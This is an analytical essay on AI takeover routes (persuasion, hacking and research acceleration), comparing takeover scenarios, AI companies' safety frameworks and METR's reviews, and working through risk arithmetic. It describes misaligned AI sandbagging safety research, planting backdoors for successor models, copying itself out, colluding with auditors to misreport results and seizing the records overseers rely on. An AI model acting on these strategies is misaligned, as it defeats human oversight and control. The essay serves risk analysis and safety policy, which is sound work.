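*My Takeaways From AI 2027* cites a precedent for building factories quickly. During the Second World War, the US government asked Ford to build a bomber factory at Willow Run, and three years later it was producing a bomber every hour. Scott Alexander attributes this speed to almost unlimited money and government support, talented managers and Ford's existing capacity. He thinks a superintelligent AI would have all of these. In 2025 OpenAI was already worth more than all the American car companies except Tesla combined, and a government racing against China would be reluctant to cause delays. The government might also set aside special zones where the AI could build factories without the usual regulations.

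The AI 2027 scenario assumes that a superintelligence could do in one year what officials in the 1940s did in three. Alexander is sceptical, but admits he has only "vague heuristics" to set against the forecasters' detailed work. Ford's Willow Run bomber plant is good evidence that a determined government can overcome slow institutions. It is weaker evidence about robots, because another company had already designed the bomber and Ford could hire people for any job its machines couldn't do.

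*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast the economy would grow if AI could do all human work but nothing else new were invented. It uses US government tables of what 402 industries bought from each other in 2017, and adds the robots and chips needed to replace the workers. If this economy reinvested everything it could, output would double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. If it reinvested only half as much, output would double every 20 months.

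MacAskill and Moorhouse's rougher examples give a wider range. If automated factories take two years to build copies of themselves, and three quarters of them are used only for that, their number doubles about every two and a half years. A $100,000 robot that earned $225,000 a year after costs would pay for itself in under six months. The second figure is a poor guide to physical growth, because it relies on today's wages, which would fall as robots multiplied, and because the earnings can't buy machines that haven't been built yet.

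The early years would be slower than any of these figures suggest. Binder points out that the economy now has few autonomous robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. He expects electricity generation to take about four years to double, and robot production to reach tens of millions of units within a few years, far short of Shulman's billion a year. Everyone could see the new factories and power stations going up, and suppliers, unions, local authorities and national governments could all delay the work.

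Binder doubts that they could stop it for good. If one American state banned the robots, investors would build them in a neighboring state, and if the United States gave them up, China might not. But this argument holds only while somebody expects to profit from the robots. If governments thought the robots might turn on their owners, they would have a reason to cooperate that they lack when they are only competing for investment.

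A small lead in AI might not become a large lead in industry. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start gives four times a rival's production, but a six-month head start gives only 1.4 times, so a rival that began with a bigger industrial base could still be ahead. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to build human-level AI and then win the industrial one. Such states might industrialize faster by reinvesting more of their output or ignoring environmental rules.

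If growth kept accelerating, though, a small lead could become overwhelming. Forethought calculates that the leading country might eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone, but only if it tried hard to outgrow the rest. The analysis leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to prevent this.

### Why people might build the army themselves

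The patient AI in Shulman's scenario lets people build the robots and the army for it. He told Patel that people might build them because governments distrust each other and fear being helpless against a rival with automated industry. A country one or two years ahead could hold off on building robot armies that might overthrow it. As others caught up, its leaders might decide that waiting was the greater risk. Automated factories would be dangerous even without an army, because AI systems would run them.

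This account explains why people would give AI so much physical power, which many takeover stories leave out. It also requires the AI systems to be hostile, their hostility to go undetected in every inspection, and governments to put them in charge of machines with no independent way to switch them off. A government could prevent the last of these failures by keeping people in command of some weapons and power supplies, though this would be somewhat less efficient.

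Rival countries could also intervene before the leader was strong enough to resist. Alexander suggests that if the United States were three months ahead of China in reaching superintelligence, China might consider attacking American data centres, or the two might agree on a joint project. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* lists a major war as one of three ways such a race could end, along with one side's victory and a loss of control over AI. The threat of attack could make the leader more cautious or make it hurry.

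Military superiority doesn't guarantee control over a population. Patel pointed out that the Taliban and the Vietcong had outlasted far better-armed opponents. Shulman answered that the foreign armies could destroy any fixed position, but that ethical, legal and reputational limits kept them from suppressing resistance person by person. He thought an insurgency against an AI that already held a territory would fail, because the AI could watch people through billions of phones and cameras. If he is right, people would have to act before the AI controlled the territory.

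Automation could help a small group of people in the same way. Rulers today need soldiers, officials and taxpayers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. A ruler whose machines followed orders would no longer have to persuade an army to fire on a crowd. Binder compares a fully automated country to a state that is funded by oil and can ignore its citizens.

### Less time to correct mistakes

All these chances to intervene depend on people noticing a problem and deciding how to respond, which AI progress does not speed up to the same extent. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 compressed into a decade. In their scenario, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have led to a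 much riskier course.

Inspections would also go out of date sooner. METR spent about 11 weeks on its assessment at Anthropic. If the company's models improved at twice the old pace, they would make about five months of normal progress in that time. At 10 times the pace, they would make two years' worth, and the inspectors would be reporting on systems the company had long since replaced.

Alexander concludes that in a very fast acceleration there would be no time for new safety laws or a public campaign. Safety would depend on a company's leaders, its alignment researchers and any employees willing to protest. He suggests that companies publish their arguments that a system is safe, so that hundreds of people could examine them instead of tens. Governments could also pass laws in advance that require a pause when a warning sign appears.

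Speed would be less of a problem if people could trust AI to do the checking, but the more research AI does, the more of the checking tools it will have designed. Shulman worried that hostile systems could build hidden weaknesses into the software of their successors. Patel compared this to the Turing Award speech in which Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, revealed that a trusted programmer could give himself secret access to other people's machines. Alexander sees the same problem with a lie detector for AI, since people would have to trust the AI systems that invented and tested it.

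People can avoid some of this circularity by using older, weaker models as monitors. In the AI 2027 ending where humanity survives, companies require their advanced systems to reason and communicate in English, and models too weak to plot against anyone read the messages. The English requirement makes the advanced systems less capable, so a company that adopted it would lose some speed.

A company with a secure lead could do that, or stop to investigate a warning, and still stay ahead. But in the earlier example, where both companies move at 10 times the old pace, a three-month pause by the leader would let the rival make up 30 of the 60 months of progress between them. A second pause of the same length would use up the rest of the lead.

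## Which routes the scenarios and safety rules cover

Takeover scenarios and companies' safety rules are public, so anyone can check whether they neglect hacking and automated AI research. Scenarios influence what researchers prepare for. Rules have a more direct effect, because they determine which abilities a company tests and how it should respond to the results.

### The scenarios

By 2021 AI safety researchers were comparing seven well-known takeover scenarios. In two "brain-in-a-box" scenarios, a single AI system suddenly becomes far more capable than everything around it. These two differ only in how the AI acquired the wrong goals. In a third, "Flash economy", AI capabilities jump just as suddenly, but the breakthrough spreads and many AI-run organisations appear at once.

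The other four scenarios unfold over years: both parts of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like*, his *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, and Production Web. In these scenarios, people automate companies and governments because it benefits them, patch the problems they notice, and eventually find that they can't take back control.

The table adds some later scenarios. It counts a sudden jump in ability as research acceleration, because writers usually expected self-improvement to cause it.

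| Scenario | Persuasion | Hacking | Research acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-in-a-box (two versions) | Optional, for talking its way out of testing | Optional, for escaping | Central |
| Flash economy | Minor | Minor | Central |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | Minor | Minor | Minor |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | Systems win trust by seeming useful | A cyberattack could set off the final crisis | Minor |
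| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | Minor | Needed for the final seizure of control | Minor |
| Production Web | AI-run firms gain influence over regulators | Minor | Minor |
| Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021) | Central, as propaganda | Minor | Minor |
| AI 2027 (2025) | Helpful but not essential | Important | Central |
| Kastner's story of a company head who quietly takes power | Central | Minor | Central, as the source of the AI's abilities |
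| TakeOverBench's persuasion narrative | Central | Overlaps, through social engineering | Minor |

Of the seven older scenarios, only *Another (outer) alignment failure story* clearly depends on hacking, and none has persuasion as its main route. In the four slow scenarios, AI systems gain most of their power because people give it to them.

The slow stories assume less about what AI can do and more about competition between firms and countries. In the first part of *What failure looks like*, the AI systems need no ability to seize power. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, people get some warning from small disasters, such as an automated factory colluding with its auditors to report excellent results when it has earned nothing. People respond by improving oversight, but the AI systems eventually take control of the sensors and records that people use to judge them. These systems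 already run factories, so they need less skill to take over than an AI that starts with nothing.

Shulman's argument about hacking partly answers the objection that, in the slow stories, people would stop using AI after enough visible disasters. People would see fewer disasters if their computers falsely reported that all was well. Hacking would have made several of the older scenarios more believable, so leaving it out was a real gap.

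AI 2027 largely filled that gap. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander predicted that AI hacking would frighten people before AI-assisted bioterrorism did, because AI was improving especially quickly at coding, hacking needs no laboratory supplies, and there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. He expected governments to step in as a result, which would leave them better prepared by the time AI could help make biological weapons. He also thought fear of China's automated hackers would make it harder to pause AI development.

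The first part of this forecast has held up well. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the US government had told Anthropic to restrict two models because of their hacking abilities, and had asked OpenAI to limit an early release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while the government assessed the model.

Research acceleration drives the plot of AI 2027, while persuasion mainly helps the AI systems get permission to build factories. Alexander noted that the story would change little if superpersuasion were impossible, because a superintelligence offering rapid growth would probably get money and government support anyway.

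Some recent stories rely on persuasion much more. The AI in TakeOverBench's narrative uses communication, long-term planning and social engineering (tricking people into, for example, revealing a password). The first source it lists is Anthropic's report on the 2025 espionage campaign, which was a hacking operation. Hacking and persuasion overlap when an intruder gets into a computer by fooling its owner.

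These counts depend on which scenarios are included. Bostrom's and Shulman's accounts would add to the total for hacking, and the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, published another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. But AI 2027 is one of the best-known takeover scenarios and gives hacking and research acceleration major roles, so it is hard to argue that scenario writers as a whole still ignore them.

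### What the safety rules cover

Several AI companies publish safety frameworks, which name dangerous abilities and describe what the company will do if its models acquire them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

| Rules | Hacking | Research automation | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
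| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Threshold | Threshold | Dropped in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | No threshold | Threshold | No threshold |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) | Named risk | A possible source of risk | Named risk |

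OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside hacking, weapons and the ability of models to act on their own. The 2025 version tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement. OpenAI now deals with persuasion through other measures, such as investigating influence operations and limiting the use of its products for political campaigning. These measures are aimed at customers who misuse a model, and would do much less to stop a misaligned AI from manipulating OpenAI's own staff.

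Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a manipulation threshold in September 2025. It applies to models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The framework deals separately with AI systems that might themselves undermine human control.

The EU code asks companies that sign it to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber-offence and harmful manipulation. Its description of manipulation includes targeting high-stakes decision-makers as well as large populations, so it comes closest to the case of an official who relies on an AI adviser. The code lists research automation among the abilities that could create such risks, rather than as one of the four. The companies themselves decide how much risk is acceptable.

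Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his review of the company's August report on its own risks, Zvi Mowshowitz called it odd to leave hacking out of the core threats. He understood the argument that hacking is not catastrophic enough on its own, but thought that in practice a company has to deal with it. The policy uses "catastrophic" only for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, and most hacking falls far short. But an AI would hack mainly to gain something else, such as control of its own supervision, so judging hacking on its own understates its importance.

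Anthropic does cover part of this danger under misalignment. According to Mowshowitz, its August report considers eight ways in which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe:

- doing safety research badly on purpose, either across the board or on particular projects (two pathways);
- hiding backdoors in code to help future misaligned models;
- corrupting the training data of future models;
- copying itself out of the company and operating on its own;
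- running a lasting rogue deployment inside the company;
- undermining research at other AI developers;
- undermining decisions within major governments.

Escape and rogue deployment resemble Shulman's hacking scenario, and undermining government decisions could easily involve persuasion. Anthropic therefore considers what its own AI might do along each route, although it has no threshold for how good a model may become at hacking or persuasion. Mowshowitz accepts that the list of eight dangers is useful but doubts that ruling them out rules out the rest. He also questions whether Anthropic's monitoring would catch a misbehaving model, since the company learned only through a later review that models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs.

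The policy also covers takeovers by people. For companies whose AI can automate research, Anthropic recommends internal controls strong enough to stop anyone, "up to and including the company's CEO", from bypassing the rules on using that AI. Kastner's story is about a company head with that kind of access.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

The first version of Anthropic's safety policy, in 2023, had a threshold for AI that could copy itself and survive on its own, but none for AI that could speed up research. In October 2024 the company reduced the self-copying threshold to a prompt for further tests and added one for AI that could significantly advance AI development. It has since rewritten the research threshold several times.

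The current threshold is meant for AI that could automate or dramatically speed up research in fields where fast progress might upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests models only on AI research, because it suits their current strengths, is easier to assess, and could make every other danger arrive sooner.

A model can cross the threshold in either of two ways. The first is being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second, "dramatic acceleration", has two conditions:

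- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would otherwise expect. The new rate must also be double the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.
- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that if the trend continues, progress will probably accelerate further.

"Twice the rate" means two years of normal progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, compute triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 9-fold. At twice the rate, it would grow 81-fold in a year. At 1.9 times the rate, METR's main estimate for Anthropic, it would grow about 65-fold.

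OpenAI's highest threshold for self-improvement requires faster progress than Anthropic's. One way to reach it is to produce new generations of models in a fifth of the time they would have taken in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. A company could therefore be well past Anthropic's level of acceleration and still be below OpenAI's.

Small changes in wording can decide whether a threshold has been passed. In February 2026 the policy referred to compressing two years of progress into one. In April, Anthropic acknowledged on its policy updates page that this could mean doubling either the progress of AI or the productivity of researchers, and clarified that it meant the first. Its research staff had just reported a fourfold gain in productivity, so on the second reading they had, by their own estimate, already passed the threshold.

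In July Anthropic narrowed the threshold again. It now excludes cases where AI makes progress much faster than it would be otherwise but the overall pace is steady or falling. Suppose ideas have become so much harder to find that progress without AI would be half as fast as before, and AI restores the old pace. AI is then responsible for half of all progress, but the company has not crossed the threshold.

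Anthropic's reason is that such a trend could continue without accelerating, and it wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. This makes sense for predicting an intelligence explosion, but a company in that position would already depend heavily on AI for its research, which would give a misaligned system many opportunities to interfere. The separate threshold for misaligned systems has to cover that danger.

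Mowshowitz expects any leading company to change its threshold, or find another way around it, if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He wants companies to keep to the original wording even then, because otherwise a commitment made in advance means little. Anthropic's revisions partly support his concern, since two of them within about three months ruled out interpretations under which the company might already have crossed the threshold. But Anthropic made both revisions publicly and explained them, and they also made the threshold more precise.

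### Whether Anthropic has crossed it

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research. By early November it was warning investors that it might soon cross that threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it.

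Her case is reasonable under the wording, because automation only has to be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling, and METR thinks it caused most of the acceleration. The doubling is harder to establish. METR's main estimate is just under two, with a wide margin of error on either side, and Anthropic would also have to choose the right earlier period for comparison. But Anthropic can cross the threshold by expecting a doubling as well as by observing one, so it does not have to wait for perfect measurements.

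The other way to cross the threshold, replacing researchers, seems further off. In Mowshowitz's account of the August report, an internal model called Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of whether it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Yet Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's combined index of benchmark scores, or about a month of progress. Mowshowitz suspects Anthropic specialised Model 2 for internal work. If so, a general index could miss some of the improvement that matters most for automating research.

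Crossing the threshold would not automatically stop Anthropic's work. According to GovAI, the first version of the company's policy committed it to pause if it could not put the required protections in place. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to follow the recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

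Anthropic does promise to delay development if it has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay would last until it could argue strongly that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The promise therefore applies when Anthropic has the least to lose by pausing, but not in a close race, when a company would be most tempted to take risks. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider a pause in other cases.

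Crossing the threshold would more certainly affect outside scrutiny. If Anthropic then published a risk report with important information removed, it would have to let at least one independent reviewer read a nearly complete version and publish an opinion.

### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed parts of two of these reports. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence inadequate. It objected to the flawed staff survey and said that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it.

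The most specific example of neglect in a company's safety work comes from Anthropic, which had a threshold for automated research but whose argument for safety dealt mainly with the last stage. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only had Anthropic's report. It relied instead on other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. The lack of public reports is fairly weak evidence, since a company might keep such a breakthrough secret.

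Anthropic then planned changes to its report, and METR took them into account in a second review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR still did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

Anthropic's August report rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence than before. The company's best tests had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between the newest models, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog. METR had far more information this time, because it was also investigating how fast Anthropic's research was moving. In its November review, METR agreed that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

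These two judgements are compatible, because an early warning should come while the danger is still low. They also mean that Anthropic may have missed its own early warning for months. The delay has probably done little harm so far, but it would do much more if models were improving at ten times the old pace.

In a separate review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove anything from the review. It removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but a veto makes even a favourable review less reassuring. Under the rules for compulsory reviews, Anthropic could block only confidential information.

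### The remaining gap

Company rules now cover research acceleration in more detail than the other two routes. All three developers have thresholds for it, and outsiders have begun to check one company's claims. Two developers have a threshold for hacking, and governments have restricted models because of hacking. Only Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation, so company rules now cover persuasion least, even though it is central to several scenarios.

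There are good reasons for this. Hacking has a clear result, and a company can at least try to measure whether its progress in AI research has doubled. The persuasion experiments give little idea of whether a model could sway a particular minister. The experiments also found little danger in everyday chatbots, so a company with limited time might reasonably test hacking first.

The experiments are least reassuring about an AI that advises a powerful person every day, and company rules have been slow to cover that case. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems focuses on AI used inside AI companies. The policy describes government use as possibly becoming relevant "down the line", but before this version took effect in July 2026, the Pentagon had announced that it would put two companies' chatbots on its network.

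## How leaving out a route changes a risk estimate

A forecaster who overlooks one of the three routes may put the risk of takeover too low, but the size of the error depends on how the routes are related. Suppose the chance of takeover is 5% by persuasion, 8% by hacking and 10% by research acceleration. (These numbers are invented.) If the routes are independent, so that the success of one tells us nothing about the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

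1 − (0.95 × 0.92 × 0.90) = 21.3%

If the routes overlap completely, so that persuasion works only where hacking would also work, and hacking works only where research acceleration would also work, the total chance is 10%. If no two routes could work in the same circumstances, their chances add up to 23%.

| Routes the forecaster counts | Complete overlap | Independent | Never work together |
|---|---|---|---|
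| Persuasion only | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Persuasion and research acceleration | 10% | 14.5% | 15% |
| All three | 10% | 21.3% | 23% |

A forecaster who considered only persuasion would report half the true risk at best and less than a quarter at worst. Leaving out only hacking makes the estimate 7 or 8 percentage points too low if the routes are separate, and makes no difference if they overlap completely.

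### Shared causes

The routes are unlikely to be independent, because they depend on some of the same things. The most important is whether the AI has harmful goals at all. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it does, and that an AI with such goals would have a 25% chance of succeeding by persuasion, 40% by hacking and 50% by research acceleration. Each route has the same overall chance as before (a fifth of 25% is 5%, for example), but the total is lower:

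0.2 × (1 − 0.75 × 0.6 × 0.5) = 15.5%

Leaving out hacking would now lower the estimate by 3 points instead of 7. The total could never exceed 20%, however many more routes the forecaster found, because an AI without harmful goals would not use any of them.

Weak monitoring and slow governments would also help an AI along every route. A few factors would help it along one route but hinder it along another. Slow AI progress, for instance, gives an AI adviser years to win an official's trust but rules out a sudden lead in research.

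Carlsmith's 2022 report shows how much of a risk estimate can depend on shared causes. He gave probabilities for six claims about the period up to 2070, each on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

- developers will be able to build, at a reasonable cost, highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand the uses of power (65%);
- they will have strong incentives to do so (80%);
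- systems that would not seek power harmfully will be much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to use (40%);
- some systems will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%);
- this will grow until almost all people have permanently lost power (40%);
- that outcome will be an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic loss of humanity's future potential (95%).

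Multiplying these together gives about 5%. The choice of route matters mainly for the fifth claim. If Carlsmith had overlooked a route and the probability of that claim should have been 60%, the total would be 7.7%. Even at 100%, the total would be only 12.8%.

Carlsmith added a percentage point or two to his estimate for catastrophes that do not fit all six claims. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, AI safety researcher Nate Soares gave an example of one: someone might accidentally release a dangerous system, even if the system did not look attractive to use. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10%, a much bigger change than his allowance for missing scenarios.

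### Chains and alternatives

Carlsmith's calculation is conjunctive, because it requires every claim in a chain to be true. A disjunctive argument has the form "A or B or C", where any one is enough. Sotala used this form in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) to answer critics who saw AI risk as a long series of unlikely events. He described four ways for AI to gain a decisive advantage, three sudden and one gradual, and argued that people would have to block them all.

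In his 2018 post, Sotala added that an AI would need only the "crucial capabilities" for a takeover, which might be hacking or social manipulation, and would not need to be superhuman at everything. How good it had to be at them would depend on the world's defences at the time.

Soares, writing as So8res (2022), took this reasoning much further in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. He listed many things that must go right for humanity to survive, in technical research, inside AI companies and in world politics, and put the chance of ruin above 90%. He conceded that the items are correlated, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. But he thought they all depended on humanity's general competence, which he rated very low.

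The commenter titotal objected that Soares had left out the premise that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity if it tried. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the essay, replied that human scientific ability is an accidental by-product of evolution and that machines built for science should far exceed it. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a similar argument that AI has many advantages over people, such as speed, and that any one of them might be enough for it to quickly outperform people. These arguments are better evidence that AI will become very capable than that it could overcome governments and companies with capable AI of their own.

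The routes to takeover are alternatives, but each is a chain of steps that must all succeed. A route with four steps, each with a 30% chance of success, works less than 1% of the time, so adding it to an estimate changes very little. The routes may also share a final step. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a "pathway-and-barrier approach", in which anyone arguing that AI could cause human extinction must explain why every barrier would fail, including people's attempts to intervene. Takeover does not require extinction, but an AI on any route would still have to keep its power once people tried to take it back. If the invented figures of 5%, 8% and 10% covered only gaining a strong position, and people had an even chance of reversing it whatever the route, the total for independent routes would fall from 21.3% to 10.7%.

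### When an AI would try

An AI with harmful goals still has to decide that a takeover is worth attempting. In a later essay, Carlsmith compared what an AI would gain from a successful takeover with what it would lose by failing and what it could achieve by behaving well. He concluded that the classic argument for AI risk relies heavily on the assumption that some AI systems will be able to take over very easily, in many different ways. If they can, they have little to lose by trying, and leaving one route out of a risk estimate hardly changes it because many others remain.

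Leaving out a route matters more when an AI has only a few risky options. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and good behaviour at 40. It will attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 40%. If its best plan using persuasion or research has a 30% chance of success and its best hacking plan has a 60% chance, it will attempt a takeover by hacking. A forecaster who left out hacking would expect this AI to behave well and put the risk from it at zero.

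The number of routes also affects how well training can restrain an AI. Developers might train a system to be extremely reluctant to lie, which would obstruct many plans based on persuasion, but a system with many other options could take over without lying. If it had only two or three options, its training might prohibit each of them. Carlsmith thought that in such cases even fairly imprecise training might be enough to restrain it.

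### The routes as parts of one process

So far the arithmetic has treated the routes as separate attempts, but one can make another more likely to succeed. In Bostrom's takeover sequence, for instance, accelerated research supplies the other abilities. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI research accelerates sharply, and that takeover by hacking has a 22% chance if it does and a 2% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of takeover by hacking is then 8%:

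(0.3 × 22%) + (0.7 × 2%) = 8%

A forecaster who ignored research acceleration would put the chance of takeover by hacking at 2%. Their overall estimate would leave out most of the risk from hacking as well as the risk from research acceleration.

Hacking can supply the computers and money that AI research needs, and persuasion can delay a human response, for example by convincing an official that a warning was a false alarm. In one of Sotala's example scenarios, Google follows the advice of a strategic AI and becomes more and more powerful. The AI writes code that people struggle to understand, and this code secretly sabotages rival AI projects until Google dominates the world. The plan needs both the company's trust and the sabotage, so a forecaster who considered only pure persuasion and pure hacking could miss it. In the invented example, 23% is therefore a true maximum only if the three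 figures also cover mixed plans.

The opposite mistake is to count a mixed plan twice. A forecaster who includes social engineering in both the persuasion and hacking figures, and then adds them, will overstate the risk. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* pointed out that defining a category narrowly lowers its estimate because it leaves some of the danger outside it.

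Some dangers may not belong to any one route. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, notes that minor failures in complex systems can interact to cause a catastrophe even when each part seems to work as intended. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2026), in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, describes a "hot mess", in which many factors together lead to disaster and nobody can identify a single cause. He guesses that if the arrival of human-level AI goes badly, it will go badly in this way. A forecaster who listed every route but ignored their interactions would still miss this kind of disaster.

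### Warning time and the choice of defences

Leaving out a route can make people expect too much warning. Suppose each route is equally likely to become usable at any time in the next 12 years, independently of the others. The average wait is six years for persuasion alone, four years for the first of two routes, and three years for the first of all three. If all three become usable together because they depend on the same general ability, the average wait is six years no matter how many routes the forecaster counts.

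An AI might also attempt a takeover before its chances are good. Sotala points out that when several AI systems could each take over eventually, one that waits risks another moving first. In his scenario "The wars of the desperate AIs", such attempts do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

Leaving out a route can lead people to choose the wrong defences even when the estimate of total risk is right. In the case of complete overlap, a forecaster who leaves out hacking still correctly reports a 10% risk. But if people then block research acceleration, the forecaster will expect a 5% risk from persuasion to remain, when the true figure is 8% because of hacking. If they also block persuasion, the forecaster will think no risk remains, although it is still 8%.

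Defences against a shared cause avoid this problem. In the earlier example with a 20% chance of harmful goals, halving that chance would halve the total risk, from 15.5% to about 7.8%, even if nobody had thought of hacking. Halving the chance that persuasion succeeds would reduce the total by less than one percentage point. Chin recommends using both broad measures and measures for particular routes. The broad ones deserve more weight when people suspect that their list of routes is incomplete.

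A defence against one danger can make another worse. Barak's example is restricting advanced models to governments or other trusted parties, which could prevent misuse but also concentrate power. He thinks helping people defend against hacking is at least as important as blocking attackers. A forecaster who left out hacking might support restrictions without noticing that they also keep useful tools from hospitals and small businesses.

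### What people forget and what they exaggerate

An estimate of takeover "by any means" covers every route in principle, but people may still forget some of them. Psychologists have tested whether people overlook omitted causes by using fault trees, diagrams that divide the possible causes of a failure into branches. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which students estimated how often each cause keeps a car from starting. Some saw a tree with six named causes and a branch for "all other problems". Others saw only three of the named causes, so their "other" branch should have included the missing three.

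In one group that saw a shortened tree, the share assigned to "other" should have risen from 7.8% to 46.8%, but it only doubled. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience did almost as badly. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested several explanations and found that a major one is that people judge by the causes that come easily to mind.

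These experiments are the best evidence that leaving out a route makes risk estimates too low. They may not apply to takeover estimates, though, because they involved a familiar machine, and takeover estimates come from people who have often spent years thinking about unusual dangers.

Listing more routes can also push an estimate too high. *Support Theory* (1994), a paper on how people judge probabilities, reports that an event seems more likely when its description breaks it into parts, and less likely when the alternatives are described in more detail. *Fault Trees*, the original paper on the car experiment, similarly found that people gave a cause more importance when it appeared as two branches instead of one. Someone who reads ten detailed takeover stories and one sentence about how people might prevent them may therefore overestimate the risk, even if every story is possible.

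Vivid stories strengthen this effect. Slovic and colleagues found that people thought homicide killed about as many Americans as strokes did, when strokes killed about 11 times as many. They also describe how leading scientists publicised remote, hypothetical risks from recombinant DNA research in the 1970s and soon regretted it, as speculation grew and the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity. A takeover by hacking is more vivid than a bank installing its updates on time, although both affect the risk.

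### How omission can overstate risk

A forecaster who leaves out an ability also leaves out what defenders can do with it. AI that finds flaws in software can help people fix them, although slow repairs reduce the benefit. Barak expects AI to eventually help defenders more than attackers, though attackers may adopt it sooner. If he is right, an estimate that assumes computer security will stay as weak as it is today would overstate the long-term danger from every plan that involves hacking.

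Research acceleration could also reduce risk. Barak imagines AI development as a continuous process in which each system helps to build and align the next. He doubts that harmful tendencies would stay exactly constant, so he expects each improvement to increase or reduce them. He is optimistic that developers can reduce them, but thinks this remains to be seen. Faster research makes the direction of change more important, and forecasters need a view on that direction to know whether leaving out automated research makes their risk estimate too high or too low.

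Weak attempts along one route may also alert people to the others. In the earlier example, a forecaster who left out hacking would report a 12.5% risk, and including it would raise the total to 15.5%. But if AI hacking incidents frightened governments into measures that cut the risk from persuasion and research acceleration by a third, that risk would fall to about 8.3%. Adding 3 points for hacking would bring the total to about 11%, so the forecaster's estimate would have been slightly too high.

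### How this applies to published estimates

The claim that leaving out routes understates risk is strongest for models that deliberately examine only one. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) covers only the research route, in which an AI repeatedly improves itself until it far surpasses humans. It acknowledges that other AI scenarios could also do great harm. Treating a probability from this model as the total risk from AI would leave out gradual takeovers and systems that were dangerous only because they could hack or persuade.

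Carlsmith's estimate is much less likely to have this problem, because his list of ways to gain power includes all three routes and his fifth claim covers any combination of them. He might still have given one route too low a probability. An omitted route could affect Soares' estimate even less, because he already puts the risk above 90% and so can understate it by less than 10 percentage points.

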